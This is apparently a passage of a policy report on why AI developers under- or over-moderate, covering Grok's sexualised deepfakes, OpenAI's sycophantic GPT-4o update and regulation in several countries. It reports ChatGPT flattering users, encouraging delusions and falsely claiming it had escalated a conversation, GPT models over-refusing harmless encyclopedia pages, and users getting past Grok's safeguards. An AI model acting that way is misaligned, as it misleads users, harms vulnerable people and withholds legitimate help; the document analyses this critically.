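The Center's definition of a sexualised image affects its estimate more than sampling error does. It included people in underwear or swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at users' requests. An image of an imaginary woman in swimwear therefore counted the same as an altered photo of a real woman, so three million is not the number of victims. The Times counted only sexualised images of women and estimated 1.8 million, which it called conservative. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*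 (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. The Center is hardly neutral, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X, but the other two counts suggest that its estimate was not far off.

The Times sorted 525,000 images with two AI models and checked some results by hand. One of the models was probably OpenAI's free moderation classifier, which the article links to. If a newspaper could find these images with free tools, xAI could have too, so the cost of detecting them does not explain why Grok kept posting them.

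X and Grok were growing quickly at the time. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Grok's app rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's rankings into the top ten. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the Washington Post, reports that the app's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Some people may have downloaded it because of the news coverage or because Musk was promoting a new model. The figures don't show how many people kept using the app or paid for it.

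Musk's first public reaction, on 2 January, was a laughing emoji. A day later he warned that people who made illegal content would face consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's first official response also blamed users and did not apologise for what Grok could do. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. The restriction greatly reduced the number of images, and payment details make users easier to trace, but critics complained that X was now charging for abuse.

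On 14 January, X stopped Grok's public account from editing real people into revealing clothes. It also promised to block such pictures elsewhere, but only in places where they were illegal. The Post found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app.

Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time.

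The problem continued for months. In April, NBC News found dozens of new images on X from the previous month, according to NewsX. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found explicit fake pictures of famous women on Grok's website, and xAI removed the ones it had identified. That month, after one of several official investigations, Canada's privacy commissioner judged the safeguards still insufficient. The companies rejected his findings and said they had removed illegal content and limited what users could do, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

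### Safety staff at xAI

According to the Post, xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Herald Business, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that the team had about six people in late 2025 and has since shrunk. The team may have grown during the year, or the two reports may count different people. The team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so neither figure covers everyone who worked on moderation. The Post also reports that xAI began recruiting more safety staff after the scandal.

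Musk spent much of 2025 pressing staff to make Grok more popular. Siddiqui and colleagues report that he promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to the chatbot. xAI instructed its sexualised companion, Ani, to act extremely jealous and expect the user's undivided adoration. The company had told staff to skip sexual material when they labelled examples, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but had relaxed that rule by the summer of 2025.

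Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's existing filters mostly detected copies of known illegal images, a method that can't catch new images generated by Grok. Staff at X also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Three senior employees responsible for safety announced their departures in early December, weeks before the launch.

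Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI. He alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders. His claims are unproven, but they are consistent with how xAI released its image generator. The company launched the tool in July 2025 and did not finish the privacy assessment until March 2026, according to Mondaq.

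Growth was probably not xAI's only motive. According to The Decoder, a former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. OpenAI and Google also wanted more users, yet their chatbots refused the Reuters requests.

Still, xAI had more to gain from lax moderation than its rivals did. Kireyev and Vitorino's study of Chatbot Arena suggested that developers with weaker models compete mainly for risky requests, and Grok was far less popular than ChatGPT. Two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved sexual content. If they are right, a strict filter would threaten far more of xAI's business than of OpenAI's.

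The strategy may have been a mistake even financially. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to list its shares, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Suppose 50 more safety staff, at €1 million each for a year, had avoided half of that sum. The company would have spent €50 million to save €230 million. Even ignoring the women's interests, it would have been wrong to skimp unless the extra users were worth at least €180 million.

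### Did users evade the safeguards?

In November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over the images, X said that users had made them by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that it had promptly tightened Grok's protections (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). xAI had already sued one user in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

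This account doesn't fit what happened in January. Grok produced a bikini picture of a friend's sister for one Reuters reporter, who had told it that the sister hadn't given permission. A person who had worked on Grok's image generator told the Post that it complied with about 90% of the undressing requests they had seen since spring 2025. That is one person's estimate, but Reuters' figure of 82% is similar.

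X's reply is more plausible for the later images. NBC found users relying on tricks to get around the new limits, and Clubic notes that guides to doing so circulate openly. PRISM Eval's tests showed that no developer can stop every determined user.

A company that blames its users should also help the police find them. xAI reports suspected child abuse material to the American clearinghouse, but the clearinghouse says more than 90% of those reports are useless because they lack key information. Filling in the reports properly would cost little and would not drive away legitimate customers.

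### ChatGPT and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI engineers prepared several updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and tested the best ones on some users. A version that staff called HH clearly performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

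The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried the update, called HH, and said that it felt off. It did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

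OpenAI's staff traced the sycophancy to training that gave too much weight to conversations users had liked. The company concluded that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. It had been working on some, but its competitor Anthropic had already developed one in 2022.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy only said that they would use a flattering chatbot again, while users in OpenAI's product test actually did return more often. The test was short, so it doesn't show whether they would have tired of HH later. The complaints suggest that many people disliked the flattery once they noticed it, even though it had done well on OpenAI's measures.

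OpenAI withdrew HH within days, whereas X took about three weeks to restrict Grok's editing feature. OpenAI probably acted faster partly because ChatGPT's own users found HH annoying, so it could have lost customers by keeping it. Many of the people who complained about Grok, by contrast, wanted X to restrict a feature that other users enjoyed.

OpenAI removed only some of the flattery when it went back to a version from March, which Sam Altman also described as too sycophantic. That version was better at mathematics, science and programming than earlier ones, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Because the same model handles every task, undoing one harmful behavior can mean giving up improvements that customers value.

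### Warnings that led nowhere

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In several cases, ChatGPT encouraged delusions or gave dangerous advice, though the cases don't prove that it caused the crises, since some of the users may already have been ill. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign propaganda and child abuse material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

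OpenAI had some warning, because its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The idea made no progress for months. A proposal to make people use a product less can fail because no product manager wants to adopt it, even if nobody rejects it for commercial reasons.

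In one of the 2025 cases, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the conversation in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This shows that the company had tools that could have detected the problem, though it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag during the conversation.

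Brooks eventually asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. ChatGPT hallucinated that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI for review, though it had no way of doing so. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After a second complaint, they sent a generic message about hallucination. Adler has some sympathy for the company, because it gets an enormous number of messages and many support workers aren't trained to help people in crisis.

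Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who have to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

By a rough calculation, having people review worrying conversations could cost OpenAI about $117 million a year. In 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each had one worrying conversation a week and a reviewer needed five minutes to read it, OpenAI would need almost 1,200 full-time reviewers, at $100,000 each per year. False alarms would add to the cost. The automated checks estimated earlier would cost only about $11 million. A developer trying to limit costs will therefore tend to spend enough on detection but hire too few people to act on the results.

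### Safer, then friendlier

OpenAI did make ChatGPT safer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, flattered users less and challenged delusions more. Psychiatrists at Stanford tested it with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. They found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks, began searching for conversations about suicide, and alerted parents if a child planned self-harm. In 2026 it reported further progress on long conversations.

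These changes had a commercial cost. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

That same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. Users could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations. Letting users choose a tone doesn't necessarily weaken moderation, since a warm chatbot can still challenge a delusion. But the timing is a concern because OpenAI was loosening its rules just as its managers were worrying about growth.

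OpenAI's conduct fits the prediction less closely than xAI's. OpenAI paid for safety work and accepted some loss of popularity, but only after deaths, lawsuits and bad publicity. When the safer model seemed to threaten growth, pressure to make it more appealing returned within about two months.

### Meta's written rules

In August 2025, Reuters revealed Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots, which were more than 200 pages long and had been approved by the company's legal, policy and engineering staff. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

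Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples involving children were mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them, but it had not yet revised some other passages Reuters had questioned.

Meta's staff had considered and approved these answers, unlike a slur that slips past a badly made filter. The document doesn't prove that they did so to attract users, and they may have wanted to keep the bots from refusing harmless requests. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta had also begun to allow explicit romantic role-play with its bots, even after families sued Character.AI over teenagers who had formed such relationships. Such role-play keeps people talking, which gives a company that sells advertising a good reason to allow it.

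### When developers gave something up

The best example of a developer tightening its rules before a public outcry is OpenAI's 2021 ban on deployers using its models for adult content. In 2020, an app called Replika was using OpenAI's model to provide artificial friends, and many users had fallen in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. Some of her colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

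That decision lost OpenAI a customer when few people outside the industry had heard of the company. The same rule would probably lose it more business today, because sexual conversation could attract a share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The ban lasted about four years before Altman announced plans to lift it.

Developers also continue to give up some growth by having their models refuse requests. OpenAI, Google and Meta lost some of the traffic that Grok was attracting when ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the Reuters requests. They may have expected to lose more from a scandal, because all three companies have other business to protect. David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI staff, told the Post that companies are now weakening such restrictions as they try to show that their user numbers are growing. OpenAI, for example, has relaxed its limits on images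 of real people.

Google also gave up a popular feature when it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people in 2024, but it acted only after users had mocked the pictures. Its decision was therefore more like the withdrawal of HH than the break with Replika.

According to the reporting, OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of repeat use than to the judgement of the team responsible for tone, and some staff at xAI did not know whom to warn. Famous cases like these help explain how such decisions go wrong, but they provide very little evidence of how often growth wins. Suppose safety staff object to 100 product changes and the company backs them 90 times. If five of the other ten changes cause scandals, the public will hear about those five and none of the 90 in which the company sided with safety staff.

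Visible harms, such as Grok's pictures, also get more publicity than hidden ones, such as dialect bias. The scandals may therefore make developers seem to ignore visible harms more often, and hidden harms less often, than they actually do.

### What company researchers study

Published research gives a broader view because it doesn't depend on scandals. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit proportionally.

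Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with the high-risk areas on the study's list, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical use, not much less than the universities' 6%. These rates, calculated from the study's counts, show that the two groups differ more in which risks they study.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 16 | 8 |
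| Sycophancy, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medical use | 6 | 15 |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, but only about a third as large a share to misinformation. This fits their incentives, since giving false answers can drive customers away but writing propaganda on request does not. The company figures come from only 24 papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation, but gaps this large would rarely arise by chance.

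Strauss and colleagues also found that companies had largely left research on ethics and bias to universities. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering. None of the companies' papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although OpenAI published its study of heavy users in March 2025, at the end of the period.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study. Their figures are consistent with this, but papers are a poor measure of spending. A company may improve a filter without publishing anything, partly because a detailed description would help people evade it. The collection also leaves out system cards, in which developers report many of their safety tests. None of the listed search terms concerns hate speech or toxicity, so the 4% doesn't measure companies' research on either.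 Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

Figures on staff and budgets would be more useful, but outsiders mostly have to get them from former employees. Even investors learn little. When SpaceX listed its shares in 2026, its filing disclosed that xAI's models were generating 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month. According to Herald Business, the filing did not mention that a substantial portion was adult content, so investors could not tell how much of that business a stricter filter would put at risk.

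## How do changes in government policy alter the incentive to moderate?

Governments can make a developer pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. They can impose legal duties and fine companies that neglect them, refuse to buy models that don't meet their conditions, or signal which rules they intend to enforce.

Government signals about enforcement can change how much a developer spends on moderation, even when no law changes. Suppose the developer that bears a quarter of the harm from its model's answers spends $4 million on moderation, when the best level is $9 million. If a law fines it for the harm it does to other people, and it expects the regulator to catch half of that harm, it expects to bear 62.5% of the total harm and spends $6.9 million. If a new government then leads it to expect that the regulator will catch only a tenth of the harm to others, its spending falls to $4.7 million.

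When a government sets a condition for selling to it, developers have an incentive to meet the condition but not to exceed it. A developer that expects to earn $20 million from government contracts will pay up to that much to qualify, but gains nothing by doing more than the condition requires. The condition may also have little to do with harm to outsiders, because governments, like other customers, buy according to their own preferences.

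### American federal policy since 2025

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. The replacement was meant to advance American dominance in AI and promote responsible innovation, according to a memo by the White House budget director, Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Biden's order had set no limits on hateful or false answers, so revoking it removed little direct pressure to moderate. The revocation mattered more as a signal that the federal government was unlikely to add such pressure.

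The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It recommended deleting references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. It also recommended that the government buy language models only from developers that keep them free of ideological bias. On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

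Under that order, models that agencies buy must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). They must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A user can therefore still ask for a one-sided speech, and a developer might be able to keep a slanted instruction by publishing it.

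The order's preamble cites an image generator, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Public ridicule had already made Google withdraw that feature 17 months earlier, so the order added little pressure to fix the error. It could have more effect on slanted text, which is harder for the public to notice.

### What the neutrality rules reward

A second memo, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into terms for federal contracts. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Most large developers already publish such material, so meeting this minimum takes little extra work. An agency that needs more can request the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output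 its filters block, and the methods and results of its bias tests.

These terms mainly reward better measurement. The memo's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, a method Anthropic had published a month earlier. OpenAI had also published a test of political slant that autumn. Both companies published after Trump's order but before the memo, which suggests that expecting a rule can be enough to make developers measure bias. They also had a commercial reason, since readers in Hall's study preferred unslanted answers.

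The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty could also be useful. Users tend to dislike a model that says it doesn't know, so a large customer that demands this gives developers a reason to train models to admit uncertainty.

But Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and by the time they extend those contracts. The memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply its principles to them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it, and a developer may not want to build a permanent testing team because of a rule that could last only two years.

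The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, came closer to rewarding less moderation. The first draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), provided that a model "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so it was aimed at refusals they could switch off, such as those from filters or standing instructions. But it also required vendors to report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that materially weakened the model's safety guardrails.

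That reporting duty remains in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The duty also covers changes that make answers more biased or less truthful. A government vendor would probably have to report a change like the one that led Grok to praise Hitler. This gives vendors a reason to test updates, although a vendor that doesn't test may never learn that it has something to report.

GSA's policy for new contracts dropped most of the neutrality language. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract because the vendor breached it, the vendor is liable for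 the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the order's value ($2.5 million on a $10 million order).

Government tests could prevent a developer from reporting only the bias test on which its model does best, and secret questions would be hard to train for. GSA's June draft allowed the agency to keep its benchmarks secret unless it used a finding of bias to take action against a vendor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. But a vendor that doesn't know the questions or what counts as ideological content can't easily work out what to improve, and may avoid whatever it thinks officials dislike.

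In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but notes that people disagree about what is ideological, so officials could use the term to exclude a company whose content they oppose. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter final text leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did.

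The rules might also change which biases developers work on. Reducing political slant can now help win a contract. Work on equal treatment of dialects should help too, since a model that rates a job applicant lower for writing in African American English is neither accurate nor objective. But the original order names DEI as an example of dogma, and a cautious vendor might avoid work that resembles it.

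Many vendors sell models they did not train. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that a coalition of contractors said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control. GSA's final clause keeps the main contractor responsible but requires only "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak duty on the deployer alone can lead the developer to do less. The documents that agencies require may reduce this risk, because only the developer can supply much of the information in them.

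The Pentagon issued its own templates for such contracts on 20 October 2026, and Harper reports that Pentagon purchasing officials must follow them. A developer can give government customers different standing instructions from everyone else, so a rule about federal purchases does not necessarily change what the public sees. The public is more likely to see a change if the developer decides that training one neutral model is cheaper than maintaining two versions.

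### State laws and the new Congress

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order opposing "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" for AI, as quoted in GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the law might force models to give false results. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new ones and lead developers to delay spending on compliance.

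The argument for a single national rule is fairly strong. A start-up has to pay for much the same legal work as OpenAI if it wants to sell in every state, and none of that work makes its model safer. But overriding state laws without replacing them would also remove pressure on developers to reduce harms that customers don't notice, such as bias in hiring.

Congress may eventually provide a replacement. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. In early December, the publication Transformer described three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Schiff's bill would also require approval before release. None is law, and any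 that passed would need Trump's signature. They focus on dangerous capabilities, so even a strict version might do little about insults or invented facts.

### Grok and the risk duties in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, and to assess a new feature before launch if it could greatly change those risks. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission began investigating whether X had met these requirements for Grok, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

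X's risk reports suggest that it hadn't taken the risk seriously. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its site. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation opened, and described intense American pressure on Europe to enforce the law less.

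In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over other matters: misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers who wanted data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct violations of the Act (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*).

Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €180 million for a company with a turnover of €3 billion. Suppose that company could hire 50 more safety staff for €50 million. If the fine were its only concern, it would hire them only if they cut the chance of the maximum fine by at least 28 percentage points. A regulator that rarely fines anyone, or takes years to do so, may therefore have little effect on a company's safety budget even if the maximum fine is large.

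The Commission can, however, press a company directly about how it funds moderation. On 3 December 2026 it made a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. The remedies it suggested in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) included adequate training and resources for human reviewers. This could address a weakness that OpenAI's conduct also illustrates, since automated checks are cheap compared with hiring people to act on the results. ChatGPT came under the extra duties for very large services in August 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

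Britain's Online Safety Act imposes similar duties on X, which must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it and remove it quickly. The media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026. The maximum fine is the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, and in the worst cases a court can order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in October, with no provisional finding that X had broken the law.

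The British law also has a large gap. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the web. The exceptions are pornographic images, which need age checks, and images that users can share with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images. A company could respond by moving a risky feature from a social network to a private app, where it might do just as much harm. X's first restrictions affected its public account more than the app, though this may have been because the public images were causing the scandal.

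During its investigation of X, Ofcom discovered that users without verified ages could sometimes see pornography. X fixed this immediately, which left children in Britain better protected, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making a finding. But if a company expects to avoid a penalty by fixing each fault after a regulator finds it, the company has little reason to look for faults itself.

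X also promised Ofcom in May that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist posts more quickly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X met the agreed targets in its first quarterly report, but that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well it removed such posts. X had improved its review speed, which is what the targets measured. If the targets also counted wrong decisions, they would be harder to meet by reviewing posts carelessly.

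The European Union's AI Act applies to developers as well as platforms. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce systemic risks. Amendments in 2026 added a ban, effective from the start of December, on AI tools that make fake nude pictures of people without their consent. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will help more than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

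The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027. Those rules require companies to check their data for bias. The delay therefore weakens protection against bias, which market pressure does little to discourage.

### Testing before release in China

China requires developers to test a model's content before they offer it to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require output to reflect "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. A technical standard from 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, specifies much of the work:

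- The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. People check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture.

A developer can't pass the Chinese test by refusing every question about politics. In this respect the test is better designed than AILuminate, whose grades don't count wrongful refusals.

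China's rules forbid discrimination and false information, but also subversion and damage to the country's image. A Chinese developer may spend heavily on moderation, but while some of that money prevents hate speech, the rest pays for censorship. Blocking a true account of the persecution of the Uyghurs harms readers, so a Chinese developer's total spending on moderation is a poor measure of whether it invests enough in protecting people.

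### Does conduct follow policy?

Researchers can test whether models change with the law by asking them the same questions over time. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) told models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues about every two weeks in the summer of 2025. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier. Wikipedia's neutral tone makes refusals easier to interpret, because a model that won't repeat an encyclopedia article is probably reacting to its subject. The table shows the results.

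| System | All pages refused or flagged | Pages on subjects sensitive in China | Pages with inconsistent results over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 2.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |

DeepSeek's results fit Chinese policy closely. It refused nearly a third of the pages on sensitive subjects, and its refusals hardly changed over time, as one would expect if it followed stable rules. It was almost as strict in English as in Chinese, so the rules also appear to affect people outside China. OpenAI's classifier also flagged these subjects more than any others, but mostly because the pages described violence, so a refusal to discuss a massacre isn't always political censorship.

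The evidence that American policy affects moderation is much weaker. In February 2025, shortly after Trump took office, OpenAI announced that its moderation would prioritize "intellectual freedom". GPT-5, released that August, refused less than a third as many pages as GPT-4.1. The drop may not be a response to the new government, because most of it came from refusals that cited the length of the text. These made up almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only about 5% of GPT-5's, and without them both models would have refused a little over 1% of the pages. Length may not always have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing a page about the Uyghurs but repeated many longer articles. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to reduce refusals, regardless of who was president.

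Some refusals became more common while the federal government was pressing for fewer restrictions. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. This coincided with news about a ceasefire in Gaza, but GPT-5 showed no such rise.

On 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. On 3 September, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. Dai and colleagues suggest a possible link but can't show one, because OpenAI announced no policy change. GPT-5's rise also came from only two pages.

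To check whether chance explained GPT-4.1's rise in refusals, the researchers gave it the same pages another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular checks. A model that refuses a page three-quarters of the time will repeat it in about one check in four, so auditors who test each page only once can easily miss a change or report a false one. GPT-4.1 probably did become stricter about abortion. Finding out why would require OpenAI's internal records, or at least a comparison with a similar model that the Texas bill did not affect.

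These audits also measure only refusals. A developer could respond to the order on "woke AI" by changing which arguments a model presents first, and the refusal rate would stay the same. Running the tests of political slant before and after a new rule would reveal more about the American policy.

### Would lighter rules correct over-moderation?

Dai and colleagues' results support the complaint that developers moderate too much. OpenAI's classifier flagged a page about Joe Biden's family because it described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. It also flagged a page on human rights in Turkmenistan. GPT-5 refused to repeat an article on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of accusations of sexual misconduct against prominent men, because the accusations might be defamatory.

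Strict laws can make excessive moderation worse if they punish harmful answers but not wrongful refusals. In the earlier example where each $1 million of moderation also blocked harmless answers worth $3 million to users, the best level of spending was $4 million. A law that made the developer pay for all the harm from its model's answers would raise spending to $9 million, unless the developer spent less to avoid losing frustrated users. A more lenient law would then be better for society, even though more harmful answers would get through.

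But no federal moderation rule required OpenAI to flag the article about Biden's family, so lighter federal rules would not have prevented the flag. Developers already have a commercial reason to reduce wrongful refusals, whereas the women in Grok's pictures had no commercial influence over xAI. Removing rules would therefore mostly address a problem that developers already have a reason to fix, while leaving people outside the market with less protection.

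The market does not help everyone whom a model wrongly refuses. Speakers of a minority dialect, for example, may be too few to affect a developer's revenue. A rule could protect them by limiting wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, and by requiring developers to provide separate results for each group. China's standard sets limits on both kinds of error, and a democratic government could do the same without adopting its list of forbidden subjects.

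## Does legal liability make developers moderate more?

A lawsuit can make a developer pay for harm it does to others. If every victim of a bad answer sued and won full compensation, the developer that now bears a quarter of the harm would bear all of it. It would then raise its spending from $4 million to the best level, $9 million. The government wouldn't need to know that level, because the developer would find it by trying to keep its own costs down.

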